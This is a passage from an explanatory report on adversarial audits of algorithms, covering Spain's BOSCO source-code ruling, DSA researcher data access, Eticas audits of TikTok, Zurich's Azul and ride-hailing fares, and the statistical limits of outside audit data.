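In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court (2025) overturned these rulings. It agreed with the government that BOSCO is a computer program protected by copyright, rather than a regulation or an official decision, which copyright would not protect. But Spanish law requires weighing intellectual property against the public interest in disclosure, so possible harm to the owner does not by itself justify refusing disclosure.

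Several considerations favoured disclosing the code. BOSCO decides whether people in financial difficulty get help, but its output includes no reasons, so they can be found only in the code. No independent authority existed to check such systems. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment, and that purpose matters less when the state has written a program for its own public duties. The court added that conditions on access, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality, could easily reduce any remaining risk.

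The court was also unpersuaded by the government experts' argument that disclosing source code makes any program's security vulnerabilities more serious. It reasoned that if this were enough to refuse access, nobody could ever obtain source code. The lower court had not weighed this risk against the benefits. The code contained no applicants' personal data, and outside scrutiny could help find and fix weaknesses. Spain had also published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

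The reasoning is strongest for programs like BOSCO, which apply legal rules automatically and belong to the state. A private vendor would have a better copyright argument, and a public body could point out that its staff make the final decision. Source code would also reveal less about a system that learned its rules from data, because an auditor would need the model's weights as well.

The judgment applies only in Spain. FSFE notes that France has treated source code as a government document since 2016, though its courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer lost a legal case seeking the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates.

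Civio won the case, but its *Management Report 2025* says that the government had still not delivered the code at the end of the year. Public bodies in Spain often fail to obey transparency rulings, and Civio counted 1,266 such failures between 2015 and March 2025. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) announced a €25,000 grant for Civio to document how public bodies were resisting the BOSCO ruling and to choose two or three cases to take to court. Civio planned to use the ruling to request other algorithms, including some used in social security and public employment services.

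### Data from the largest platforms

Article 40 of the DSA offers researchers two kinds of access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. Both are for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or threats to fundamental rights and elections. Neither covers credit scores, benefits programs or prison risk tools.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts on public pages and the number of reactions to them. Platforms must provide this data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers don't need a university post, so non-profit groups can qualify. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and show that they need it. In practice they apply to the platform, which has little reason to help people who may criticise it.

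The Commission fined X in December 2025 partly for obstructing this kind of access. It found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers. The decision suggests that a platform cannot use its terms to forbid what Article 40(12) allows. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data.

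Article 40(4) gives "vetted" researchers access to data the public cannot see, which could include records of what a recommender system showed to different groups. Researchers have been able to use it since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which excludes most journalists and campaign groups, and must publish their results free of charge.

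A researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator in the platform's home country, or to the one in their own country, which passes the application on. The home coordinator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

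On that timetable, someone who applied on the first day could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision, and longer for any data. Many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so one national regulator handles much of the work. Researchers also have to specify the data they want without seeing what the platform holds, although the rules require platforms to publish an overview of it.

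This route could eventually provide some of the best evidence available to outsiders, though an audit based on it would count as cooperative.

### Lawsuits, cost and privacy

Researchers can collect data without relying on the operator, but scraping a site or creating test accounts often breaks its terms of service. In the United States, researchers long feared that this could also be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. In 2020, a federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms is not a crime under the Act, in a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake profiles. The Supreme Court also interpreted the law narrowly the next year, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database.

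Operators can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles was probably not hacking, but a judge ruled in 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. EU countries must criminalise serious cases of unauthorised access that involve getting past a security measure, and they can adopt stricter laws. An auditor who works in several countries therefore needs legal advice in each.

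A threat may be enough to stop an audit. In the summer of 2021, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch ended a study of Instagram's feed that used data from about 1,500 volunteers who had installed a browser add-on. It did so after a meeting at which, it said, Facebook threatened more formal action. The same summer, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers.

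In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published research critical of the platform. A trial judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. By then the group had been in litigation for months against a much richer opponent.

Facebook justified its actions in both 2021 cases partly by citing privacy. The privacy risk is real, although operators have an obvious interest in raising it. The Uber files could cover nearly a decade of a driver's working life. Binns and colleagues obtained ethical approval, removed names and other identifiers, and did the first processing on a laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office that only one senior employee could use. A small community group might struggle to take the same precautions.

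The requests also take a lot of work. Platforms often respond only after complaints to regulators or pressure from lawyers, and the researchers say the audit would have been impossible without Worker Info Exchange's years of effort. In 2023, in a case the organisation supported, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to tell several drivers more about its automated decisions. Civio spent about seven years on BOSCO.

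Official documents can also miss the harm that matters most to the people affected. At the meeting the European AI & Society Fund described, BLAM UK, a group investigating the London police's use of AI surveillance, said that freedom of information requests and statistics had failed to capture the surveillance's emotional and social effects. The group decided to involve the community directly in its research.

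### Samagra Vedika: an audit without access

Amnesty International and Eticas tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but were unable to test it. The state has used the system since 2016 to help check whether people qualify for benefits. It combines records from several government databases using "entity resolution" software, which decides whether two records refer to the same person. If it links a poor applicant to someone else's car or house, the applicant can appear too rich to qualify.

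A 2024 investigation by Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective described a widow who lost her subsidised food because the system had confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. When India's Supreme Court ordered officials to recheck cancelled food cards, they found that thousands of eligible families had lost theirs. This was strong evidence that the state had wrongly excluded people, but it did not show how many of the errors came from the matching software rather than from bad records or careless officials.

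A family could report only that its benefits had stopped. To measure how often the software wrongly linked two people or failed to link two records of the same person, auditors would need to test it on pairs of records they already knew did or did not match. Black-box access would have been enough for this. They would also want to know which databases the state used, how similar two records had to be before the software linked them, and whether officials checked the result.

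Amnesty said in April 2024 that it had spent a year designing the audit and trying to carry it out. It blamed its failure to finish on the difficulty of getting access to the system and on the secrecy of the developers and the authorities. The matching software was supplied by a private company, Posidex Technologies, which Amnesty said had not replied to its letter before publication. Spain's Supreme Court gave weight to the state's having written and owned BOSCO, an argument that would not have helped here because the software came from a private company.

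Amnesty instead published a technical explanation of entity resolution, with advice for future investigators. Amnesty could describe how this kind of software fails, but could not estimate how often it had failed in Telangana.

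## How an adversarial audit gathers evidence

In its 2023 guide, Eticas Foundation divides an adversarial audit into nine steps, six for planning and three for carrying out the plan. Auditors can change the order or skip steps. They spend much of the planning finding a legal way to observe a system whose operator won't help, because their access largely determines which methods they can use.

### Planning

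First, the auditors choose a system that may be harming people and that they can at least partly observe. The idea might come from earlier research, news reports, users' complaints or a campaign group. Eticas Foundation then recommends a quick feasibility check with four questions:

- Can the auditors reach any part of the system, for example through a website?
- Is any of its code open source, or does a public record contain information about it?
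- Can the auditors reach the people it affects?
- Can they observe its inputs or outputs, directly or indirectly?

An audit can continue if any answer is yes, so the requirement is easy to meet. Samagra Vedika, the Indian welfare system that auditors could not test, would probably have met it because journalists had already reached affected families. If every answer is no, Eticas Foundation suggests requesting information from public authorities or contacting organisations that know the people affected.

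In the second step, the auditors study the context by reading earlier research and interviewing experts to learn what the system is for and which kinds of bias to test for. One example is population bias, which arises when the people a system is used on differ from those it was designed for. The guide also encourages auditors to look for groups that earlier studies have neglected.

Third, auditors list everyone involved: who built the system, who uses it, who promotes it and whom it affects. The users and the people affected may be different. A recruiter uses a CV-screening tool, for example, but its results affect the applicants.

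The fourth step is a full feasibility assessment. The auditors identify every possible source of data and judge whether these sources together would reveal enough about how the system works or how it affects people. They also check the law and, for websites and apps, the operator's terms of service. Eticas Foundation warns that an audit "may not be feasible at this time" if the auditors find no access point, or only illegal ones. It doesn't say whether a breach of the terms of service should also stop an audit. Eticas went ahead with its own audit of TikTok after noting that TikTok's terms were stricter than those of most large platforms.

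Fifth, the auditors form alliances with affected communities or groups that represent them. Eticas Foundation recommends signing a contract that sets out what each side will do and, where possible, paying the partner for its time. Sixth, the auditors decide on the scope, timetable, methods and research questions. They should state the questions as claims that the data could prove or disprove.

### The seven methods

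The guide describes seven methods, and most audits use more than one.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code audit | Public or legally disclosed code and, if available, training data | The system's rules, variables and objectives | What did the developers design the system to do? | Some harms appear only in use, and code is rarely available |
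| Scraping | Repeated queries, sent by hand or by a script | A large set of prices, search results or recommendations | How do results vary by place, time or query? | The platform may detect the script and respond differently |
| Sock puppets | Accounts that auditors create to imitate users with chosen characteristics | What the system shows each account | Does changing one characteristic change the results? | Fake accounts only roughly resemble real users |
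| Crowdsourcing | Records that users donate, or that a browser add-on collects | A record of real use | What does the system show or offer real users? | Volunteers may be few and unrepresentative |
| Experimental user audit | Real people following the auditors' instructions | The system's response to each person | Does the system work equally well for different groups? | Recruiting enough suitable people is difficult |
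| Comparative output audit | Published scores or predictions, and the real outcomes or a benchmark | Error rates, overall and by group | How often is the system wrong, and for whom? | Operators seldom publish the necessary outputs |
| Ethnographic audit | Interviews, surveys and observation | Accounts of how people use and experience the system | How does the system affect people in practice? | Personal accounts can't establish on their own that the system is biased |

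Adversarial auditors can sometimes audit an operator's code, because some operators publish it and others have to disclose it in court. Of the seven methods, a code audit comes closest to a cooperative audit.

Eticas Foundation recommends combining a method that observes the system with one that examines its effects on people. If that is impossible, auditors should at least read the relevant research and interview experts.

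### Collecting and analysing the data

The last three steps are data collection, analysis and recommendations. Participants should sign a consent form that explains the risks and how the auditors will store and anonymise the data. The auditors should record what the data cannot represent, such as other places, periods or groups. They then calculate error rates or test for differences between groups, look for common themes in interviews, and validate the results where possible.

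In its advice on analysis, the guide prompts auditors who find no bias to ask how they could refine their method, but it has no matching prompt for auditors who do find bias. This is risky because an auditor who keeps changing the test until it finds bias will eventually find some by chance. Publishing the planned analysis before collecting the data would make the results more convincing.

In the last step, the auditors recommend specific fixes to the operator and suggest questions for regulators to ask.

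### TikTok: nine accounts and 1,620 videos

Eticas audited TikTok to test whether its recommendations varied with a user's attitude to migration, the politics of the user's city and the timing of the 2022 US midterm elections. Eticas created nine sock puppet accounts with positive, negative or neutral attitudes to migration, in US cities that leaned Democratic, leaned Republican or were politically mixed. A bot trained the accounts by watching, liking and sharing videos with political messages about migration.

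Between 8 October and 1 December 2022, the auditors repeatedly saved the first 20 videos on each account's "For You" feed, which TikTok's algorithm selects. They collected 1,620 videos in nine batches per account and classified them by features such as subject and sentiment.

Location and attitude towards migrants made little difference to the recommendations, and TikTok recommended almost no political videos about migration. Eticas' *Auditing TikTok. Social media's treatment of migrants* reports that 0.6% of recommendations to the anti-migrant profile had a political message. If that profile covered three of the nine accounts, this would be about three videos out of 540. Eticas concluded that TikTok personalised political content only weakly and focused on entertainment.

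Another possible explanation is that the training didn't work. TikTok may have detected the bots, or the accounts may not have watched enough political videos to influence their feeds. Eticas also collected the data through TikTok's website because the phone app, which most people use, was harder to study. Most earlier TikTok audits also used the website, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which introduces a method for auditing the app.

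Later research makes it harder to conclude that TikTok is politically neutral. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 sock-puppet experiments for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* and found a systematic partisan skew in the platform's recommendations. They studied a different election, and TikTok may have changed in the meantime, so Eticas may still have correctly described what its nine accounts were shown.

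### Automating the sock puppets

A sock puppet has to react to every video it sees, and a bot that follows simple rules, such as watching anything with a certain hashtag, can easily react wrongly. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes a bot that responds to each video's content.

When a video appears, the software collects its title, description and author and transcribes the speech. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then labels the video's topic and, for controversial subjects, its stance. The bot follows a fixed rule. If the video matches the interest and stance assigned to the account, the bot watches it to the end, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise it skips the video after a second or two. The bot has to be fast because TikTok would treat several seconds spent on a short video as a sign of interest.

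The researchers tested GPT-4.1's labels on 350 videos that they had classified by hand. It identified the topic correctly 95% to 98% of the time and the stance 90% to 100% of the time, though the researchers checked stance on only 50 videos per topic. They still had to help create the accounts, because platforms may ask for a phone number or set puzzles that are hard for software to solve.

In one audit of TikTok, KInIT assigned its test accounts positions on US politics, vaccines, climate change and the flat-earth theory. The feeds soon shifted towards each account's interests. The effect was strong for US politics, but TikTok seemed to steer accounts away from topics associated with misinformation. The politics result contrasts with the weak personalisation Eticas found in 2022, which suggests that the way auditors train their accounts may greatly affect what they find.

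A second audit tested whether TikTok obeyed the Digital Services Act's ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors. The researchers gave the same interests, such as beauty or gaming, to accounts posing as minors and accounts posing as adults. TikTok appeared to follow the rule for advertisements that companies buy through its own system. But it also showed the minors' accounts promotional videos from influencers and brands, some not labelled as advertising. These videos matched the accounts' interests more closely than the formal advertisements shown to the adults' accounts did. An outside audit was well suited to this question because the auditors could directly record what TikTok showed users.

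Other researchers let the language model choose how to respond to each item. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this on a live platform, with each agent's persona based on survey data rather than invented by the model. The researchers compare results for the same persona under different conditions, which they argue cancels out the model's biases. This should work only if those biases stay the same across conditions.

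### An insurer's facial recognition assistant

Azul, a virtual assistant from the insurer Zurich, used a webcam to estimate a person's age, body mass index and smoking status, and quoted a price for life insurance. Eticas wanted to know whether Azul worked as well for people with Down syndrome as for others. Scraping and sock puppets were impossible because Azul needed a real person in front of the camera, so the auditors chose an experimental user audit.

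They first needed a partner to help recruit participants. To persuade disability organisations that the question was worth studying, they ran a pilot on 120 photographs from the internet using DeepFace, an open-source tool for analysing faces. It identified 43% of the women with Down syndrome as women, compared with 80% of the other women, and made no mistakes with men in either group.

Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) reports that the tool was 72% accurate overall at identifying the gender of people with Down syndrome, compared with 97% for others. But the 97% figure appears to be the model's previously published accuracy. The pilot's own results imply 90% for people without Down syndrome, so the gap was large but smaller than the audit suggests.

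Cedown Jerez, a Spanish organisation for people with Down syndrome, then helped recruit 20 participants for the main test. A comparison group had 20 people without the condition, and everyone was aged 19 to 32. Each participant completed the Azul process and was asked to save the final screen with the quoted price.

| Average error in Azul's estimates | With Down syndrome | Without Down syndrome |
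|---|---|---|
| Age | 7.19 years | 4.45 years |
| BMI | 3.82 points | 2.98 points |

Eticas prints the age errors as percentages, but its explanation shows that they are in years. Azul tended to overestimate the ages of people with Down syndrome, although it estimated that two women in that group, aged 23 and 24, were 5 and 8. Its errors for the comparison group were smaller and more balanced.

The difference in BMI errors is harder to interpret. The participants with Down syndrome had BMIs from 22.3 to 37.9, compared with 18.1 to 27.6 in the comparison group. A system that estimated a fairly average BMI for everyone would make larger errors in the first group even if Down syndrome had no effect on its estimates.

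Eticas had also planned to test the insurance quotes for bias, but the published results don't compare prices. Eticas plausibly argues that overestimating someone's age could make their insurance more expensive. But Azul asked people to confirm its estimates before it gave a price, so it isn't clear how often a mistake would have affected the quote. The audit is reasonable evidence that Azul misjudged the ages of these participants with Down syndrome by more than those of other participants, but it doesn't show that they would have paid more.

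### Ride-hailing fares in Spain

Eticas' *Adversarial audit of ride-hailing platforms* (2023) examined whether Uber, Cabify and Bolt complied with Spanish competition, labour and consumer law. Its partners were Observatorio TAS, which defends platform workers, and the Taxi Project, which campaigns for taxi workers. The Taxi Project prepared the section on price-fixing and had an interest in the result, because the platforms compete with taxis.

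In one audit of ride-hailing fares in Spain, the auditors used a script to request fares on 15 routes in Madrid and Andalusia every ten minutes for three months, or about 13,000 requests per route. They then measured how closely the companies' fares moved together, using a correlation that is 1 when two fares rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.66 for Uber and Bolt on five of the eight Madrid routes, and between 0.40 and 0.46 for Uber and Cabify on all seven Andalusian routes.

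Eticas concluded that the pricing algorithms of Uber, Cabify and Bolt "appear to collude". This goes well beyond the evidence, because fares would also rise together if rush hour or bad weather increased demand for all three companies. Eticas argues that demand is an unlikely explanation because Cabify's and Bolt's fares were only weakly related, but the relationship could also be weak if their algorithms responded differently to the same demand. Spain's competition authority had already examined complaints about Uber and Cabify and found in 2020 that they set their prices independently. A better test would compare fares at similar times of day and check whether one company's price changes regularly followed another's.

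For the section on labour law, the auditors interviewed drivers and a manager at a company that employs them. They also obtained screenshots of the app that Cabify provides to such managers. The screenshots showed that each driver had an internal score, separate from the public customer rating, and that drivers with similar hours and earnings could have different scores. The auditors could not have found this by collecting fares. They still could not tell how Cabify calculated the score or whether it led to penalties.

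For the section on consumer law, Eticas wanted to know whether people in poorer neighbourhoods paid more for rides. In June 2022 it asked passengers in Madrid to request their trip records from Uber and donate them to the audit. The process was too cumbersome, and too few people took part.

The auditors collected fares for 20 short routes in richer and poorer parts of Madrid and Málaga. They reported that the price per kilometre tended to be lower in richer areas, with correlations ranging from −0.11 for Uber to −0.37 for Cabify, and described these results as statistically significant. None of them is significant with only 20 routes, since chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as even the strongest, Cabify's, about one time in nine. Cabify's result also depends heavily on two routes in a poor part of Málaga, where it charged €12.48, more than twice its fare on any other route.

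Crowdsourcing can work better with an organised group. *FairFare* (2026) describes a tool that researchers built with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate how much of each fare the platform keeps. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips, and union organisers said the results helped them influence state policy. Drivers probably have a stronger reason than passengers to share their records, and a union can help them keep doing so.

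### When communities help set the questions

Eticas later began another ride-hailing audit to find out whether Roma neighbourhoods in Spain faced higher prices or worse service. The auditors needed to know exactly where Roma communities lived, but many settlements were informal and missing from official records. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma people for many years, gave them its own location data. The audit was unfinished in January 2025, according to *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum).

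A community-led audit keeps the nine steps but involves affected communities from the start. In the 2023 guide, an audit can begin with a community's concern, but forming alliances is the fifth step. In a community-led audit, the auditors first listen to people's experiences, then agree with them on what harm to look for and how to test for it. Community members may also recognise patterns in the system's behaviour that an outsider would miss. For the audit of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison risk tool, the rights group Irídia identified people to interview and conducted the interviews.

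Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank the seven methods by how much they let communities participate directly. Experimental user audits come first, followed by crowdsourcing and ethnography. Communities mostly advise and observe when auditors use scraping or code review. They can still shape a technical audit, for example by choosing realistic characteristics for sock puppets.

*Empire Amplifier* (2026), a community-informed audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, shows how an automated test can reproduce local conditions. The researchers ran sock puppets on computers physically in the country and set the browser language to Kyrgyz. They used each sock puppet only once, so that earlier viewing could not affect later results, and recorded recommendations from the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar. In an earlier YouTube audit, Eticas used a simpler method, imitating users in Canada and the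 UK by routing its connection through those countries.

Community-led auditors also agree in advance on how the community could use the results, such as in a lawsuit or a campaign for a new policy. This can make an audit more useful, because a court may need different evidence from a campaign. It also gives the partners a stake in the findings, as the Taxi Project had in the ride-hailing audit. The 2023 guide advises auditors to put the audit's robustness first when deciding how to work with partners.

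Eticas has since expanded this approach into practical guides. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (December 2025) announced one for communities, civil society organisations and independent auditors without inside access. Eticas developed this guide within the DIVERSIFAIR project, and it combines technical methods such as scraping and bots with interviews about people's experiences. Eticas' *Latest News* presents a 2026 guide that builds on the 2023 guide and illustrates the method with six audits from four countries.

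Auditors who are more closely involved may also hold more sensitive information. A map of Roma settlements, for instance, could help someone harm the people living there. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend sharing code, data and instructions so that others can repeat an audit, but publishing only summaries or artificial data when the originals are sensitive. Other researchers can apply for access to the original data under a special licence.

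## What outside data can and cannot show

Outside auditors often have few observations. Their data may come mainly from people who complained or volunteered, and the system may have changed since the data was collected. Auditors can measure and partly correct some of these problems, but others limit what they can claim however carefully they work. Access to the operator's data would solve only some of these problems.

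### How many observations an audit needs

If a system treats two groups identically, its results for two samples of people will still differ a little by chance. To judge whether a gap is more than chance, auditors divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, give the usual formula. With n people in each group and an overall rate of p, it is:

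standard error = √[p(1 − p) × 2/n]

At the conventional 5% level, a gap in either direction is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors.

In an invented example, a system rejects 6 of 20 people in one group and 4 of 20 in the other. The rates are 30% and 20%, but the standard error of the gap is about 14 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. If the system instead rejects 87 of 290 people and 58 of 290, the rates don't change, but the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

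Before collecting data, auditors can calculate how many people they need in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (its power). An auditor needs about 290 people per group to tell 30% from 20%, and about 1,090 to tell 25% from 20%. With 20 people per group, the audit can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 40 points or more, such as 60% against 20%.

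Eticas tested an insurer's facial recognition assistant on 20 people per group. Eticas compared average errors in estimated age and body mass index, so this formula does not apply directly. But 20 people per group would have been far too few to show that the insurer rejected one group somewhat more often.

Error rates require even more records, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people, such as those who reoffend for the false negative rate. If 20% of released prisoners reoffend, an auditor comparing false negative rates of 30% and 20% needs 290 reoffenders per group, and therefore records on about 1,450 released prisoners per group.

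The formula also assumes that the observations are independent. Videos recommended to the same account are not, because they reflect the same history. If each account supplies m videos, and r is the average correlation between two videos from the same account, then:

effective sample = total videos / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Eticas collected 1,620 TikTok videos, 180 from each of nine accounts. If videos from the same account had a correlation of 0.05, a figure invented here for illustration, the full set would carry about as much information as 163 independent videos. Adding accounts would have helped more than collecting more videos from the same nine.

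### Who is missing from the sample

A larger sample does not help if it leaves out the people the auditor needs. In a hypothetical example, the police use a tool to predict whether a woman's partner will attack her again. A support group has the records of 100 women who were attacked after the police scored their cases.

| | Attacked again | Not attacked again |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | Unknown |
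| Not labelled high risk | 40 | Unknown |
| Total | 100 | Unknown |

The false negative rate is 40 / (60 + 40), or 40%. The false positive rate depends entirely on the right-hand column, so the support group cannot calculate it.

This gap is serious because the support group's 100 records would be identical whether or not the tool performed better than chance. Suppose there were 900 other women. If the tool labelled 90 of them high risk, its false positive rate would be 10% and its balanced accuracy 75%. If it labelled 540 of them high risk, its false positive rate would be 60% and its balanced accuracy 50%, which is no better than chance.

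Even the false negative rate is reliable only if the records represent all the women who were attacked. Women whose risk the police had underestimated may be more likely to seek help from the group. If all 40 of them sought help, but only 30 of the 60 women labelled high risk did, the group would calculate a rate of 40 / 70, or 57%.

The police response affects the table too. Suppose protection prevented attacks on another 40 women whom the tool had labelled high risk. Without it, there would have been 140 victims, and the tool would have missed 40 of them, a false negative rate of 29%. The tool looks worse in the table because the police acted on its warnings. The operator's own records have the same flaw, since nobody can observe what would have happened without protection.

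Records can also disappear before an auditor collects them. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what test accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' official research interfaces returned later, sometimes after months. Some posts had become unavailable because of deletion, moderation or changes in account visibility. An auditor who relied on the official data would probably underestimate how much harmful content users had seen, because moderators are more likely to remove harmful posts.

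### Guessing who belongs to a group

Outsiders often don't know people's race, nationality or disability, so they infer it from a proxy, such as a name or neighbourhood. In the United States, a common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates race from surname and address. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car-loan company.

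If people's results depend on their real group alone, and not on anything else connected with the proxy, the error follows a simple rule:

measured gap = true gap × [P(group | proxy yes) − P(group | proxy no)]

P(group | proxy yes) is the share of people the proxy places in the group who really belong to it, and P(group | proxy no) is the share of everyone else who do. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove an equivalent result in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*.

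Suppose an auditor uses a proxy to infer who belongs to a group. In this invented example, 80% of the people the proxy places in the group belong to it, as do 10% of the rest, and the system rejects 30% of the group and 10% of other people. Among those the proxy places in the group, the rejection rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. Among the rest, it is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10%, or 12%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 14 percentage points, which is 0.7 times the true gap of 20.

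An auditor who knows both shares can divide 14 by 0.7 and recover the true gap. But the smaller gap is harder to detect, so the auditor would need about 120 people per proxy group, compared with about 60 if group membership were known.

Proxies for race can be very inaccurate. Imana and colleagues applied BISG, which estimates race from surname and location, to 100,000 voters in North Carolina and assigned a race to anyone whose estimated probability was above 50%. About 47% of the people they classified as Black were white, and 14% of those they classified as white were Black. With these error rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear to be about 7, assuming the system treated everyone who wasn't Black alike. In simulations of biased advertising, these errors hid bias when the sample or the bias was small.

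Proxies can be relied on to make auditors too cautious only while the assumption holds. When it fails, they can exaggerate the gap. Chen and colleagues give an example with two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 people from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who guesses people's group from their neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points, whereas the simple rule would have predicted 16.

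The rule fails here because the proxy predicts the lender's decision as well as the applicant's group. This will often happen with neighbourhoods, since income varies between them and affects many decisions. Chen and colleagues also analysed about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew the applicants' race. Their estimates of the racial gaps in approval were too large when they used neighbourhood to assign each applicant to one race, and too small when they used probabilities instead.

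Even highly accurate proxies for race can distort an audit. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared inferred race with self-reported race in North Carolina data on car insurance prices. It found that proxies could make disparities look smaller or larger, depending partly on how the errors varied with an area's racial make-up and economic conditions.

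A proxy can even hide a gap completely, as in this invented example of loan applications:

| | Group members approved | Other people approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood 1 | 36 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Neighbourhood 2 | 3 of 10 | 47 of 90 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 39 of 90 (43%) | 61 of 110 (55%) | 100 of 200 |

An auditor who uses neighbourhood as a proxy for group membership can find no gap between two neighbourhoods even though the lender approves group members less often in both. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) makes the general point that fairness between proxy groups does not imply fairness between the real ones. The best safeguard is probably to ask a random subset of people which group they belong to. The auditor can then estimate how often the proxy is wrong and whether its errors are related to the system's decisions.

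### Separating the algorithm from everything around it

An accurately measured gap may have little to do with the algorithm. In an invented example, a welfare system flags suspicious applications and staff reject some of the flagged ones:

share rejected = share flagged × share of flagged applications rejected

Outsiders learn that the office rejected 15% of applicants from group A and 8% from group B, but these rates don't show whether the algorithm or the staff caused the gap. The system may have flagged 30% of group A and 16% of group B, with staff rejecting half the flagged applications in each group. The algorithm would then account for the whole gap, and the office would need to fix the software. Or the system may have flagged 20% of both groups, with staff rejecting 75% of the flagged applications from group A and 40% of those from group B. The algorithm would then account for none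 of the gap, and the office would need to retrain its staff.

If the system does flag group A more often, the reason might be an existing inequality, such as less stable incomes in that group or worse official records on its members. On a platform, women and men may see different job advertisements because they click on different things, or because other advertisers pay more to reach women.

Researchers dealt with a similar problem long before they audited algorithms. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024) describes an American experiment from the early 1970s in which white and minority couples with the same story asked about flats in 25 buildings. Landlords told 80% of the white couples that a flat was available, but told fewer than half of the minority couples the same. In later studies, researchers sent employers CVs that were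 identical except for randomly assigned names. Because the names had no systematic connection with anything else on the CV, a difference in replies beyond chance must have come from the names.

Pairing can also reduce the number of observations an audit needs. Suppose an auditor submits 100 pairs of CVs to a screening tool, identical except for the name. In this invented example the tool accepts both CVs in 30 pairs, neither in 42, only the CV with name A in 20, and only the one with name B in 8. The pairs with matching results cancel out:

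- Gap = (20 − 8) / 100 = 12 points.
- Test statistic = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 2.27.

The test statistic is above 1.96, so the gap is significant. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and compared acceptance rates of 50% and 38%, the statistic would have been only 1.71.

Auditors of online advertising use the same idea. They run two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, such as one for a job that mostly men do and one for a job that mostly women do. If women are expensive to reach that day, this affects both advertisements, so Imana and colleagues attribute any difference in who sees them to the platform's algorithm. Evidence of this kind contributed to a US Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, which agreed in 2022 to introduce a system to reduce bias in how it delivers advertisements for housing, jobs and credit.

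With personalised feeds, auditors have to match each account's history as well. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, researchers trained a TikTok account and then cloned it, so that they could try different settings on copies with the same past. KInIT, which matched the interests of its minor and adult accounts, also needed a baseline, because an account interested in beauty would see some beauty advertisements anyway:

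profiling effect = share of advertisements matching the account's interest − share on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests

If those shares were, hypothetically, 40% and 25%, the profiling effect would be 15 percentage points. Without the baseline, an auditor could mistake a topic's general popularity for an effect of profiling.

In a paired test, a name may suggest social class as well as ethnicity, so the auditor measures the effect of the name and not necessarily of ethnicity alone. The auditor must also be able to choose the inputs. This is usually impossible with government systems, such as those used in immigration, where Urman and colleagues say outsiders cannot audit systems without official data.

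Platforms can run the strongest experiments, by randomly assigning real users to different versions of a feed. X did this to compare its algorithmic feed with a chronological one. But *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* notes that such experiments are rare and depend on the platform's discretion.

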